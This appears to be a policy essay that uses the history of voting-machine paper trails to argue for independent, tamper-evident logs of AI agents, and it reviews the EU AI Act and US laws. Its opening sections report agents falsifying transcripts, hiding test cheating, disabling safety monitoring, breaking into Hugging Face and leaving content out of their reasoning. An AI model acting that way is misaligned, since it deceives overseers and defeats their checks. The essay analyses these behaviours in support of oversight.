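A chain of thought can be useful even when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought do better than monitors with access only to actions, and that leading models can generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that the chain of thought tends to be faithful when a model needs to write out the steps to perform the task.

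Models now need to write out less of their reasoning. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, the hardest maths problems that earlier models solved without written working would take a strong student about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

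UK AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models omit things without being told to. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

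Investigators could turn to other evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists a model's actions, its messages to other systems and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while working) alongside its reasoning. After interviewing 25 experts, the institute concluded that existing oversight methods largely work well today, but the experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm if the written reasoning became less useful.

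An AI log needs to include reasons, which strengthens the case for keeping the chain of thought and storing it where the harness can't edit it. But independent storage can prove only that the model wrote the text, not that the explanation is accurate.

### An agent with access to its own log

If a voting machine's records are false, the cause is a fault or a person who tampered with the machine. An AI agent, by contrast, can alter its own records in the course of its work, even without a motive to do so. For example, if an agent with administrator rights is told to free up disk space and its own logs are the largest files on the disk, it may delete them simply to finish the task.

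An agent may also have something to gain from hiding evidence. If its training rewarded high scores, it may have learned to cheat on tests and conceal it. Constantin reports that most of the models in UK AISI's test would not admit to cheating when asked. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that nobody yet knows why the OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks.

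Agents have so far been fairly bad at concealment. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points out that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. Rein, who works at METR, still wants developers to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and to treat the systems that record and display it as critical to security. A transcript might contain text that misleads a human reader or instructs an AI model that reads it.

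A second AI system that monitors the first may be less independent than it seems, and the same might have been true of a second voting machine. The NIST working group warned that separately developed programs can share components. Two copies of the same model share all their weights, so they are likely to miss the same problems.

A company can protect a voting machine's memory by keeping people away from it, but it often has to give an AI agent broad access to a computer for the agent to be useful. This difference strengthens the case for independent records more than any other. The agent's record has to be sent immediately to a place the agent can't reach, before a later step can change it.

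### The principle and the instrument

These differences are a good argument against copying the paper trail, but not against the whole analogy. Most of an agent's actions have no voter who could check a printout, and no hand count could establish whether the agent behaved well. The reason for paper trails is unaffected, since it was that people needed evidence the machine had not written.

Both sides of the voting debate separated that principle from the use of paper. Castro opposed a paper requirement but still wanted a verifiable audit trail. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford (2008), replying to Shamos on a mailing list, pointed out that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, did not insist on paper. It wanted a physical record that voters could inspect and that would serve as an independent check on the machine.

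In voting, software independence led back to paper because of conditions that mostly don't apply to AI. The Election Assistance Commission had asked for ways to achieve it without requiring a specific technology, but the NIST working group found that every option was likely either to require paper in practice or to allow undetectable errors in recording votes. Only the voter knew the intended vote, and secrecy prevented anyone else from keeping a copy with the voter's name on it. A supplier can keep an email from an AI agent, and a bank can keep a record of the agent's payment, so an electronic record can be independent without paper.

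Nobody needs voting machines to learn this, since accountants have long compared one party's books with another's. The bank ledger is also a better model than the ballot box for designing AI records. The paperless DRE is more useful as a warning, because election officials bought it without an independent record and learned only after a disputed result what they could not prove.

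## What the rules require to be recorded

Officials bought paperless DREs under a federal law that required a paper record. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 set standards that every voting system used in a federal election had to meet from January 1, 2006. One standard, still in its original wording in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, requires each system to "produce a permanent paper record with a manual audit capacity". The paper must be available as an official record in any recount.

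In practice, a paperless machine could meet that wording by printing the contents of its memory after the polls closed, though the wording seems to rule such machines out. AI rules could likewise require a log without requiring that anyone else be able to check it.

### Printing the memory after the polls close

The audit clause requires that voters have a chance to correct errors "before the permanent paper record is produced", but it doesn't specify when the machine must print the paper or whether the voter must see it. Supporters of paper trails could take this wording to mean a printout that becomes permanent once the voter approves it, while buyers of paperless machines could take it to mean a summary screen, with the printout following hours later.

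DREs could produce the later printout because they stored each voter's set of choices, as voluntary federal standards had specified since 1990. Saltman wrote in OpEdNews that printing these sets after the polls closed appeared to satisfy the law. He added that many computer professionals were unhappy with the law as officials interpreted it.

Suppose a voter chooses Jones and sees Jones on the screen, but a fault makes the machine store Smith and print that name that night. The voter has had a chance to check, and officials have counted a permanent paper record, but nobody has noticed the error.

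Darryl Wold, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, made this objection in a legal analysis and concluded that the Act must require paper that the voter had seen and verified.

In 2004, South Carolina was considering bids of about $30 million for voting machines that gave voters no paper. Joseph Neal, a state legislator, sent Wold's analysis to the state's attorney general, whose office rejected it (South Carolina Attorney General's Office, 2004). The office reasoned that the Act mentions a chance to correct the vote before the machine produces the paper, but not the voter checking the paper itself. When a law states one requirement, courts often assume that the legislature meant to leave out others of the same kind.

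The office also relied on bills that members of Congress had introduced to require voter-verified paper, which suggested that the Act didn't already require it. One sponsor, Rush Holt of New Jersey, had complained that the Act guaranteed only a printout of whatever the machine recorded, and the office treated his complaint as evidence against Wold's reading.

Wold was right about what a useful recount needs, but the office had the stronger argument about the text, because the clause required paper without specifying what the paper had to be able to prove. Two years later, South Carolina was one of six states where voters could use only paperless machines.

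A separate clause requires that voters can verify their choices before casting the ballot. The U.S. Department of Justice's opinion *Compliance of Direct Recording Electronic Voting Systems With Help America Vote Act* (2003) concluded that a summary screen was enough, with audio for voters who could not see it. The department was asked whether California could add a printout that blind voters couldn't read, and it decided that California could. It did not rule on the audit clause. In a footnote, the department states that its analysis assumes the screen, the audio and the paper are all reliable methods of verification, although the screen's reliability was the point in dispute.

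Federal technical guidance was no stricter, since its definition of a DRE's audit trail allowed a printout made from the machine's memory. NIST's working group notes that version 1.0 of the voting system guidelines defined the trail as a paper printout of votes cast, which officials may use to cross-check the electronic totals.

The clause's one clear effect was to help remove mechanical lever machines. A lever machine added each vote to a running total and kept no record of individual ballots. According to the Herald-Standard's *Election official says lever voting machines still ok*, a Pennsylvania official explained in August 2005 that the machines had to go because federal standards required a machine to be able to produce a paper printout. A county that replaced its lever machines with paperless DREs could at least check the new machines' addition.

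### What the courts accepted

Lawsuits in Florida and Pennsylvania challenged recounts from stored votes. Both courts upheld this kind of recount without deciding what the federal audit clause meant.

Fifteen of Florida's 67 counties used paperless touchscreens. State law called for a manual recount of overvotes and undervotes when the margin was a quarter of a percent or less. Florida at first exempted touchscreens, because they prevented overvotes and because looking at a blank could not show what the voter had wanted. An administrative law judge struck down the exemption, so the state wrote a new procedure:

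1. Officials print the stored ballots from every machine that recorded an undervote in the race.
2. Teams find the blanks and count them by hand.
3. They compare their count with the number of blanks the machines reported.
4. If the numbers match, they certify the machine result. If not, they count at least twice more and investigate any remaining difference.

Officials also had to decide whether each voter had made a "definite choice" to leave the race blank. Under the emergency version of the rule, they decided this by looking for whatever marking the machine's manufacturer said meant an undervote. A blank caused by a machine fault could therefore count as the voter's choice.

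Representative Robert Wexler and three others argued that this denied touchscreen voters the meaningful recount that voters with paper ballots received. A federal appeals court disagreed in June 2006. In *Wexler v. Anderson*, Kravitch (2006) wrote that the constitutional question was whether touchscreen voters were less likely to cast an effective vote, which the plaintiffs had not claimed. She reasoned that the state had good reason to recount the two kinds of votes differently, because paper ballots can carry stray marks that a person can interpret and touchscreens record no such marks. She left malfunctions and security to the certification process.

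Less than five months later, Sarasota County's machines recorded 18,412 blanks. Printing and counting them could confirm that number but could not explain it.

The Pennsylvania case began in 2006, when 24 voters challenged the state's approval of six DRE models, including the iVotronic. A 1980 state law required an electronic voting system to "provide for a permanent physical record of each vote cast". The voters argued that this meant a paper record made at the time of the vote. The state's supreme court ruled against them in February 2015. Stevens (2015), in *Banfield v. Cortés*, relied partly on a dictionary definition of "provide for" as preparing for a possible event, and concluded that a machine met the requirement if it could print the votes on request. He also noted that the legislature had expressly allowed systems that register votes electronically.

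The court treated the state's routine recount in the same way. After each election, counties had to use a different type of device to recount a random sample of 2 percent of the votes or 2,000 votes, whichever was fewer. The court decided that officials could print the sample from the machine's memory and count it by hand. In a county with 300,000 votes, the sample would be 2,000, and all 2,000 printouts would match the machines' records even if the machines had switched votes before storing them. Stevens saw the recount as a test of whether the machine had added correctly, and rejected the argument that it had to test whether the machine had captured what voters wanted.

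Two judges in the lower court had disagreed on the first point. They thought electronic data was not a permanent physical record, partly because someone could alter it in ways a human observer could not detect. Stevens accepted that the voters had a valid security concern but told them to take it to the legislature. That was a reasonable interpretation of the statute, but it left unresolved the problem the voters had brought to court nine years earlier.

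### Closing the gap

The Committee on House Administration's *Voter Confidence and Increased Accessibility Act of 2007* recommended replacing the audit clause with a requirement for a voter-verified permanent paper ballot, but the bill never became law.

States acted sooner, and by about 2007, Pew, a nonprofit research organization, found that far more of them required VVPATs, though not all did. Unlike the federal clause, these laws required the machine to print the paper while the voter was still there to read it. Sixteen states also required officials to check a share of the ballots or precincts by hand.

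A draft of the federal guidelines published for comment in August 2007 already defined software independence, but the Election Assistance Commission did not adopt version 2.0 of the guidelines (VVSG 2.0) until February 2021. A system can meet the software independence requirement with paper that voters can check or with end-to-end cryptography, but not with a printout from the machine's memory.

VVSG 2.0 therefore requires software independence and lets manufacturers choose the technology. The 2002 Act required a paper record, which machines produced without being software-independent. The VVSG guidelines are voluntary and bind a county only if its state has written them into its own rules, and Louisiana still uses its old machines.

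### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the main legal duties to keep AI logs. They apply to *high-risk* systems. Some systems qualify because of a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Others qualify because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its work.

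Article 12, as Zhao quotes it, requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and to helping the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 doesn't list individual events for most systems, but logs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

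Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

An employer that uses an agent to sort job applications must keep the agent's logs if it controls them. If the agent runs on the software company's servers and only that company controls the logs, the company must keep them. If the agent rejects an applicant on January 10 and the log is kept for exactly six months, it may be gone by the time the applicant complains in August, unless the system's purpose or another law required longer storage. Stevens notes that American election officials must keep records of federal elections for 22 months.

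The articles don't specify whether the system's own software may be the only writer of the log, so a harness that records its own actions can satisfy them, just as a DRE could satisfy the 2002 Act by printing its own memory. "Technically allow" is close to Pennsylvania's "provide for", since both describe something the system must be able to do. The EU rule is stronger in one respect, because Articles 19 and 26(6) also require companies to keep the logs the system generates.

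None of the three articles requires a hash chain or other tamper evidence, or a second record that could show whether the log is complete. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorized outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. But in a dispute with the provider, the party with a reason to change the log may be the one that lawfully holds it.

Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The rejected applicant has no such right, though Article 86 may entitle the applicant to an explanation of the agent's role in the decision. A regulator could compare the employer's log with the provider's if both had kept one, but the comparison would help little if the same software wrote both.

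In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group provides both. The amendments also clarified its powers to inspect a company remotely or on its premises. These changes matter most when a developer runs agents on its own model, because it then holds every copy of the call records.

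### When the EU duties start and what they miss

No company has to meet the logging duties yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For products covered by Annex I, they now begin on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although Orrick gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

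The Commission may also limit several requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for some Annex I products where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the amended text that allows this. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.

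Many agents will never fall under these duties. An agent that emails suppliers about delivery dates is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 would not require its owner to make sure it keeps a log, even if a wrong date cost the supplier a lot of money.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model taking a test, so the exclusion would probably have covered them. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant the test to stay isolated. Although the break-in was the best-documented agent incident of the year, the Act's logging duties would therefore probably not have helped with it.

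### Standards for the contents of a log

Technical standards could make the EU duties more specific. Two projects cover logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that also covers transparency and human oversight. Zhao, who surveyed guidance in September 2026, describes the standards bodies as still drafting theirs on logging. Orrick says problems with technical standards helped cause the delay in the high-risk rules.

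These documents may matter more than their status suggests, because under the AI Act a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If the final standard accepted a log written only by the harness, most companies would have little legal reason to add a second one. The standard could instead require a record from a separate gateway, which would give Article 12 some of what the 2002 Act lacked.

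A working-group draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, goes further on tampering. The draft covers how AI agents prove their identity and permissions, and it states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". IETF documents use capitals to mark requirements for anyone who claims to follow them. But the draft is unfinished and, as Zhao points out, creates no legal duty.

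Zhao also found that the seven items the draft requires in each audit record include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect. A record could therefore show that an agent had sent an email but not who received it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends logging those details in a 2026 guide.

Scientists broadly agree that agents should be auditable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from leading AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on AI agents lists auditability as the third of ten principles, after giving agents as few permissions as possible and making their identity traceable.

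The consensus has no legal force and describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy one. It warns that the methods behind the ten principles vary in maturity. It also argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better research will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use it. The history of voting machines supports this argument, since researchers had defined software independence by 2006, fifteen years before the federal guidelines adopted it.

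### State and federal rules in the United States

American states have so far focused on the most advanced AI developers and the danger of large-scale harm. They mainly require developers to write documents about their own safety work, not to keep logs of what their agents did.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may remove sensitive information from published documents, but must then keep the full text for five years. These unredacted copies preserve evidence of what the company knew about its risks, though only the company writes them.

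New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A report can prompt an investigation, but a developer can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI didn't notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives officials one source of information that the company doesn't control. An engineer who saw a colleague delete part of a log could report it. But officials can't plan an audit around such reports, because the reports depend on someone seeing the problem and deciding to speak.

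Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with a legal mandate is in a better position than METR was at OpenAI. But if the harness wrote the only log, the auditor would have no independent record to check it against, which was the difficulty GAO faced in Sarasota.

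Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could ask for records while agents were still running, which no investigator can do months later. They could also notice early if a record was missing, but they would still need something to compare with the company's log.

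### The rules compared

The table gives the minimum each set of rules requires. Companies and election officials can do more, and other laws may give courts access to the same records.

| Rule | What is recorded | Who writes it | Who may inspect it | Tamper evidence required? | Independent record required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 Act, as officials read it | Each vote, on paper | The voting machine | Officials in a recount | No | No |
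| State paper-trail laws | Each vote, on paper the voter can read | The voter or a machine | Officials in recounts and, in some states, audits | Varies | Yes, if voters check the paper |
| VVSG 2.0 (voluntary) | Votes and evidence for checking the outcome | The voter or a machine | Officials, and voters for their own ballots | Yes | Yes, or an equivalent cryptographic check |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | The AI system | The company and, on request, authorities | No | No |
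| IETF draft (no legal force) | Agents' requests and permissions | The software that follows the draft | Nobody by legal right | Yes | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | The developer | The public or state officials, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No | No |

None of the AI rules in the table requires a record written by anyone other than the party being examined. The IETF draft comes closest to a technical safeguard, but a harness could satisfy its rule on tampering by sealing an incomplete log. The EU's duties have the widest legal reach, and companies will have to decide how to meet them before December 2027. A company that builds only what Article 12 requires could have six months of logs and still be unable to prove to a customer that they are accurate.

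## What the missing paper trail cost

Some counties that bought paperless DREs replaced them within a few years, while others kept them until they wore out. The costs included the machines, the paper added later, storing and counting that paper, and disputes that nobody could settle without it. Most published figures cover a single state or county, so they don't give a national total. Prices below are not adjusted for inflation.

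### Buying before there was a standard

Congress decided how much to spend on voting equipment before anyone had settled what an auditable machine had to do. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that estimates of the cost of replacing the country's equipment ranged from about $0.5 billion to $5 billion, depending on the goal. The 2002 Act authorized $3.86 billion, which also had to pay for recruiting poll workers, improving access and running pilot studies.

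States received less than that at first. For the largest program, Congress authorized $3 billion but appropriated only $2.3 billion in 2003 and 2004, according to a 2025 table by the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission counts $4.15 billion in grants to states and territories by September 2020, but Congress appropriated about $1.2 billion of that in 2018 and 2020. None of these totals shows how much was spent on DREs.

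Florida's figures are more useful because its counties made different choices under the same law. After the 2000 election, the state told each county to buy either touchscreens or optical scanners. Fifty-two counties bought scanners, which cost less, and the other 15, which together had more than half of the state's voters, bought touchscreens, according to Florida Trend's *Plastic*. Miami-Dade County paid $24.5 million for 7,200 touchscreens, or about $3,400 each.

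In 2007 Florida ordered those 15 counties to stop using touchscreens for most voters by July 2008. In October 2007 The New York Times reported that Miami-Dade still owed $15 million on its machines, more than $2,000 for each one it was about to discard. Six counties together owed $33 million. The state appropriated about $27.9 million of its federal money for optical scanners and related purchases, according to the Florida Department of State's *2009 Update to Florida's HAVA State Plan* (2009).

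Georgia bought more than 22,000 touchscreens for 3.7 million registered voters, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Diebold declares Georgia touchscreen election a success* (2002). The U.S. Election Assistance Commission Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Administration of Payments Received* (2006) reports that the state had spent $63.6 million in federal election grants by the end of 2005, or about $2,900 per machine and $17 per registered voter. These figures only roughly indicate the price of the machines, because states could also spend the grants on things like voter education, and Georgia added some of its own money.

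Maryland's touchscreen system cost $65 million. NBC Washington's *Maryland Virginia To Scrap Electronic Voting Returning to Paper Ballots* reported that the state planned to return to paper in 2010 and expected to keep paying for the discarded machines until 2014. Instead, Maryland kept using them. According to the Maryland State Board of Elections, the legislature had required a paper record in 2007, but budget problems delayed the money until 2014, and voters first used the new system in 2016. Maryland therefore avoided paying for machines in storage, but held several more elections without a paper record.

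### The price of adding paper

Georgia found in 2006 that it could not add paper to its DREs by attaching printers, seemingly the cheapest method, because Diebold made none that fitted the models the state owned. For a trial in three precincts, the state had to use a different Diebold model with a built-in printer connection. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Voter Verified Paper Audit Trail Pilot Project Summary Report* (2007) concluded that adding paper would mean replacing the entire system, which was then less than five years old. The summary gives no price for the printer.

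Maryland considered leasing paper-based equipment for its September 2006 elections. A bill in the House of Delegates put the cost at $12 million, but the manufacturer, ES&S, estimated $39 million for one year, according to Capital News Service's *Elections company lawmakers differ on costs* (2006). About $9.9 million of the ES&S estimate was for some 2,000 machines the state might not have needed. Without them, the lease would still have cost about $29 million, more than twice the lawmakers' figure.

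Maryland's 2014 lease cost roughly $25 million for the machines alone, according to CBS News' *Paper Ballots Return To Maryland Elections*. The state would apparently have paid more for one rushed year than it later paid to lease a system it had time to plan for. The two deals covered different equipment and periods, so the difference is not an exact measure of the cost of hurrying.

Georgia's 2019 contract covered 30,000 ballot-marking devices for $107 million, or about $3,600 each, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The state had about 7 million registered voters by then, according to *Georgia is one of a few states relying on touchscreen-and-paper voting* (Niesse, 2020), so the contract cost about $15 per registered voter.

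Hand-marked ballots would have required far fewer machines. Verified Voting (2020) put the cost of new equipment for about 3,000 Georgia polling places at around $30 million. It used prices quoted to Michigan, which were $4,200 to $5,600 for a scanner and $2,700 to $4,500 for a device that disabled voters could use. One of each in every polling place, at the highest prices, comes to

3,000 × ($5,600 + $4,500) = $30.3 million

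before software licenses and servicing.

| Equipment | Total | Per machine | Per registered voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade's paperless DREs | $24.5 million | $3,400 | No figure |
| Georgia's paperless DREs (federal grants spent by 2005) | $63.6 million | $2,900 | $17 |
| Georgia's ballot-marking devices, 2019 | $107 million | $3,600 | $15 |
| Hand-marked ballots in Georgia (estimate) | $30 million | $4,200–5,600 per scanner | $4 |

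Georgia's election officials also counted ten years of running costs and reached the opposite conclusion. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Hand-Marked Paper Ballot System to Cost Georgia Taxpayers over $200 Million* estimated that hand-marked ballots would cost up to $224 million over a decade and touchscreen-marked ballots $150 million. The OSET Institute (2019) called it unusual for the office to publish these figures while the legislature was considering a bill to give every voter a ballot-marking device.

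Common Cause, which campaigns on election issues, objected that the state had assumed a price of 55 cents per printed ballot when other quotes were 28 cents. That is a large error if the quotes were comparable, but it probably doesn't account for the entire gap. A saving of 27 cents per ballot would make up the $74 million difference only if Georgia printed

$74 million / $0.27 ≈ 274 million ballots

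in ten years, or nearly four a year for each registered voter. Common Cause had other objections to the estimate too. Still, the dispute shows that the equipment price alone can't establish which system is cheaper, because hand-marked ballots cost more to print.

### New purchases in 2025 and 2026

Louisiana expects to pay about $100 million to replace its paperless machines. The plan includes touchscreens that print paper ballots, climate-controlled storage, cybersecurity and risk-limiting audits (Wollfarth, 2026, *New Louisiana voting machines will cost $100 million*). In February 2026 the state had set aside $75 million and needed another $25 million. It was still evaluating systems in December.

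The contract Louisiana failed to complete in 2018 was worth up to $95 million, according to Biz New Orleans' *Phase 1 of New Louisiana Voting System to Cost $12 Million*. The delay has therefore added little to the headline price, though the two plans may not cover the same things. But it has made the old machines harder to maintain. Nobody makes the parts any more, so technicians take them from working machines to repair broken ones, according to WBRZ's *How the Louisiana Secretary of State plans to replace voting machines* (2026).

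In 2025 Collin County, Texas, spent $2.3 million, about $3 for each of its 750,000 registered voters, to switch from ballot-marking devices to hand-marked ballots. The devices already produced paper, but they printed a code for the scanner that voters could not read. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought to ban most equipment of this kind. The Texas Tribune's *Some Texas counties replace touchscreen voting machines after Trump order* reports that local activists had also lobbied against the machines for years.

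The county had used its 1,500 devices since 2019. After six years, it put about 1,200 into storage and kept about 300 in service for disabled voters. The county's elections director, Kaleb Breaux, thought the old system had worked well. A federal election commissioner had told state officials not to expect mass decertification soon, so the county was spending partly because of a rule that might never take effect.

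Two states that had already returned to paper are also buying new equipment. Groves (2026), in *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028*, reports that in September 2026 Georgia's lawmakers were hoping to choose a successor to the 2019 system in time for the 2028 presidential election. In July, Maryland approved a $109 million contract, including a base of nearly $85 million, to replace the equipment it had introduced in 2016. Sears (2026), in *Board approves $109 million voting machine contract despite concerns*, reports that critics objected because the system lacked some state and federal certifications. Replacing old equipment is a regular expense for any voting system, with or without a paper record.

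### Did adding paper later cost more?

These bills seem to show that adding a paper record later cost more than building it in would have. But some of the machines were due for replacement anyway, and their owners lost nothing by buying paper-based successors. The loss from retiring a machine early is the price of the years it had left. If P is the price, u the number of years in use and L the number of years the machine could have lasted, the loss is

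P × (1 − u/L)

Miami-Dade used its touchscreens for about six years. Nobody knows how long they would have lasted, but Georgia used its touchscreens for 17 years. The county lost about $12 million, half of the $24.5 million it spent, if a reasonable life was 12 years, or about $16 million if it was 17. The loss per machine was $1,700 to $2,200, less anything the county earned by selling them.

The $27.9 million for new equipment was not a further loss of that size, because the new scanners had a useful life of their own. But the 15 counties would probably have spent less if they had bought scanners at the start, as 52 others did, instead of adding a paper record later. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Cost of Voting Technology* (2012) reviewed cost comparisons from California, Maryland, North Carolina, Miami-Dade County and Butler County, Ohio. In each case, researchers or officials had estimated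 that scanners would cost less than DREs.

The claim is wrong for Georgia, which replaced its touchscreens when they were 17 years old. The state would have needed new equipment by then even if nobody had wanted paper records. The same is true of Louisiana, whose oldest machines have lasted about twice as long, and largely true of Maryland.

Georgia's position in 2007 helps explain why states waited to replace their machines. Georgia had paid roughly $63.6 million for machines that could last 17 years. Scrapping them after five would have wasted 12/17 of that, or about $45 million. Waiting avoided that loss, but voters went another 12 years without a record that anyone could recount.

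A fair comparison would also include DREs that came with printers from the start, which is difficult without the printer's price. In Georgia, however, the only way to add a printer after 2002 was to replace the machine. Building one in would have been cheaper unless the printer cost more than the value left in the machine when it was replaced, which seems unlikely.

The same formula applies to paper-based equipment. If Georgia retires its 2019 devices after eight years and they could have lasted 12, it will lose a third of $107 million, or about $36 million, which is more than Miami-Dade lost. A state can therefore require paper from the beginning and still waste money if it later decides that it bought the wrong kind of paper-based equipment.

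### Blank rolls and paper jams

A voting machine with a printer doesn't always produce a readable record. In May 2006, voters in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, used Diebold touchscreens that printed each vote on a roll of thermal paper. A study the county commissioned from the Election Science Institute, a research group, found that nearly 10 percent of the paper records were "destroyed, blank, illegible, missing, taped together or otherwise compromised", as quoted by IT World Canada.

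Some poll workers had loaded the paper backwards, so the printer left no marks on it. Other rolls had crumpled, torn, or come out with long gaps where votes might have been missing (Seligson, 2006, *The Coming Paper-Trail Debacle?*). Under Ohio law the paper was the official ballot in a recount, so if the election had been close enough for one, officials would have had no usable official record for roughly one vote in ten.

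Accounts of the study differ on whether the 10 percent refers to machines, rolls or individual paper ballots. The distinction matters in a local race, where one machine may hold a large share of the votes.

Diebold called the report inaccurate and misleading, and its spokesman blamed most of the paper problems on badly trained poll workers. Michael Vu, the county's election director, pointed out officials could reprint a missing record from the machine's memory, but acknowledged that the copy might not qualify as an independent, voter-verified ballot. David Dill, who founded Verified Voting, called the failure rate a "complete disaster". He thought a better design would have made mistakes harder to make, and he preferred scanners in polling places to printers on DREs.

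Dill was right about the design, since a manufacturer can shape a roll so that it fits only one way. The blank rolls are also more evidence that voters rarely check the paper, because anyone who looked at it before casting a vote should have noticed it was blank.

According to Election Updates, ESI compared the individual paper ballots, printed summaries, election archive and memory cards and found that the four sources did not agree. The study therefore did not show that only the paper was faulty. Princeton CITP's *E-Voting, Up Close* argued that paper and memory are useful together because they fail in different ways. That is a good reason to keep both, but paper with a 10 percent failure rate was a poor safeguard.

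Georgia's trial went more smoothly. Of the voters interviewed as they left, 95.6 percent found the machines easy to use and only 3.5 percent reported a printing problem. About 79 percent said they had reviewed the paper, a much higher share than researchers have found by watching voters. Officials reported paper jams and longer voting times, which meant each polling place would need more machines. They also worried that printing the votes in order put ballot secrecy at risk.

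Each of the 2,038 voters in the trial produced about a foot and a half of paper. The state estimated that a general election would produce about 2.5 million feet, or roughly 470 miles, and that officials would have to store it for two years.

### Counting the rolls by hand

Officials in the three Georgia precincts counted every race on every roll. The paper totals matched the machines' exactly, but only after the counters had made mistakes and started again, often because they had included ballots that voters had canceled. Counting the 976 ballots in Cobb County's precinct, each with 42 races, took 408 hours of labor, or about 25 minutes per ballot. The state's summary gives five minutes, apparently because a digit is missing. The average across all three precincts was about 21 minutes per ballot.

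Cobb County put the cost of the count at $3.01 per ballot, or about $541,000 for the 179,652 votes cast countywide. The county's own estimate for the total was $520,000 and 120 days of work. State officials concluded that a similar count across Georgia would cost millions of dollars and delay the official results for weeks or months.

Those figures are for a complete count of 42 races, which hardly anyone would need. One race works out at

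$3.01 / 42 ≈ 7 cents per ballot

A typical audit covers one or two contests and between 1 and 10 percent of the ballots, machines or precincts, according to States United's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts*. A comparison audit may need 310 ballots for a 2-point margin. At Cobb's rate, even checking all 42 races on those ballots would cost about $930. Finding each ballot would take longer on a continuous roll than among separate sheets.

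Accuracy is a more serious problem. In *An Examination of the Auditability of Voter Verified Paper Audit Trail*, Goggin and Byrne asked 40 Rice University students to each count two races from a roll of 120 ballots. The students cut the ballots apart, set aside the ones marked "rejected", and tallied the rest. They got the right margin in only 46 of 80 counts, or 57.5 percent. On average, their margins were wrong by 6.2 percent.

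Errors in the candidates' totals were greatest when the race was lopsided and the roll had more rejected ballots. Goggin and Byrne suspect that students paid less attention to the "rejected" mark once they could see who was winning. Students who were more confident in their totals were no more accurate.

Each student worked alone, whereas election offices usually have two or three people count the same ballots. If three people worked independently and each had a 57.5 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least two would agree on the correct margin is

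0.575³ + 3 × 0.575² × 0.425 ≈ 61 percent

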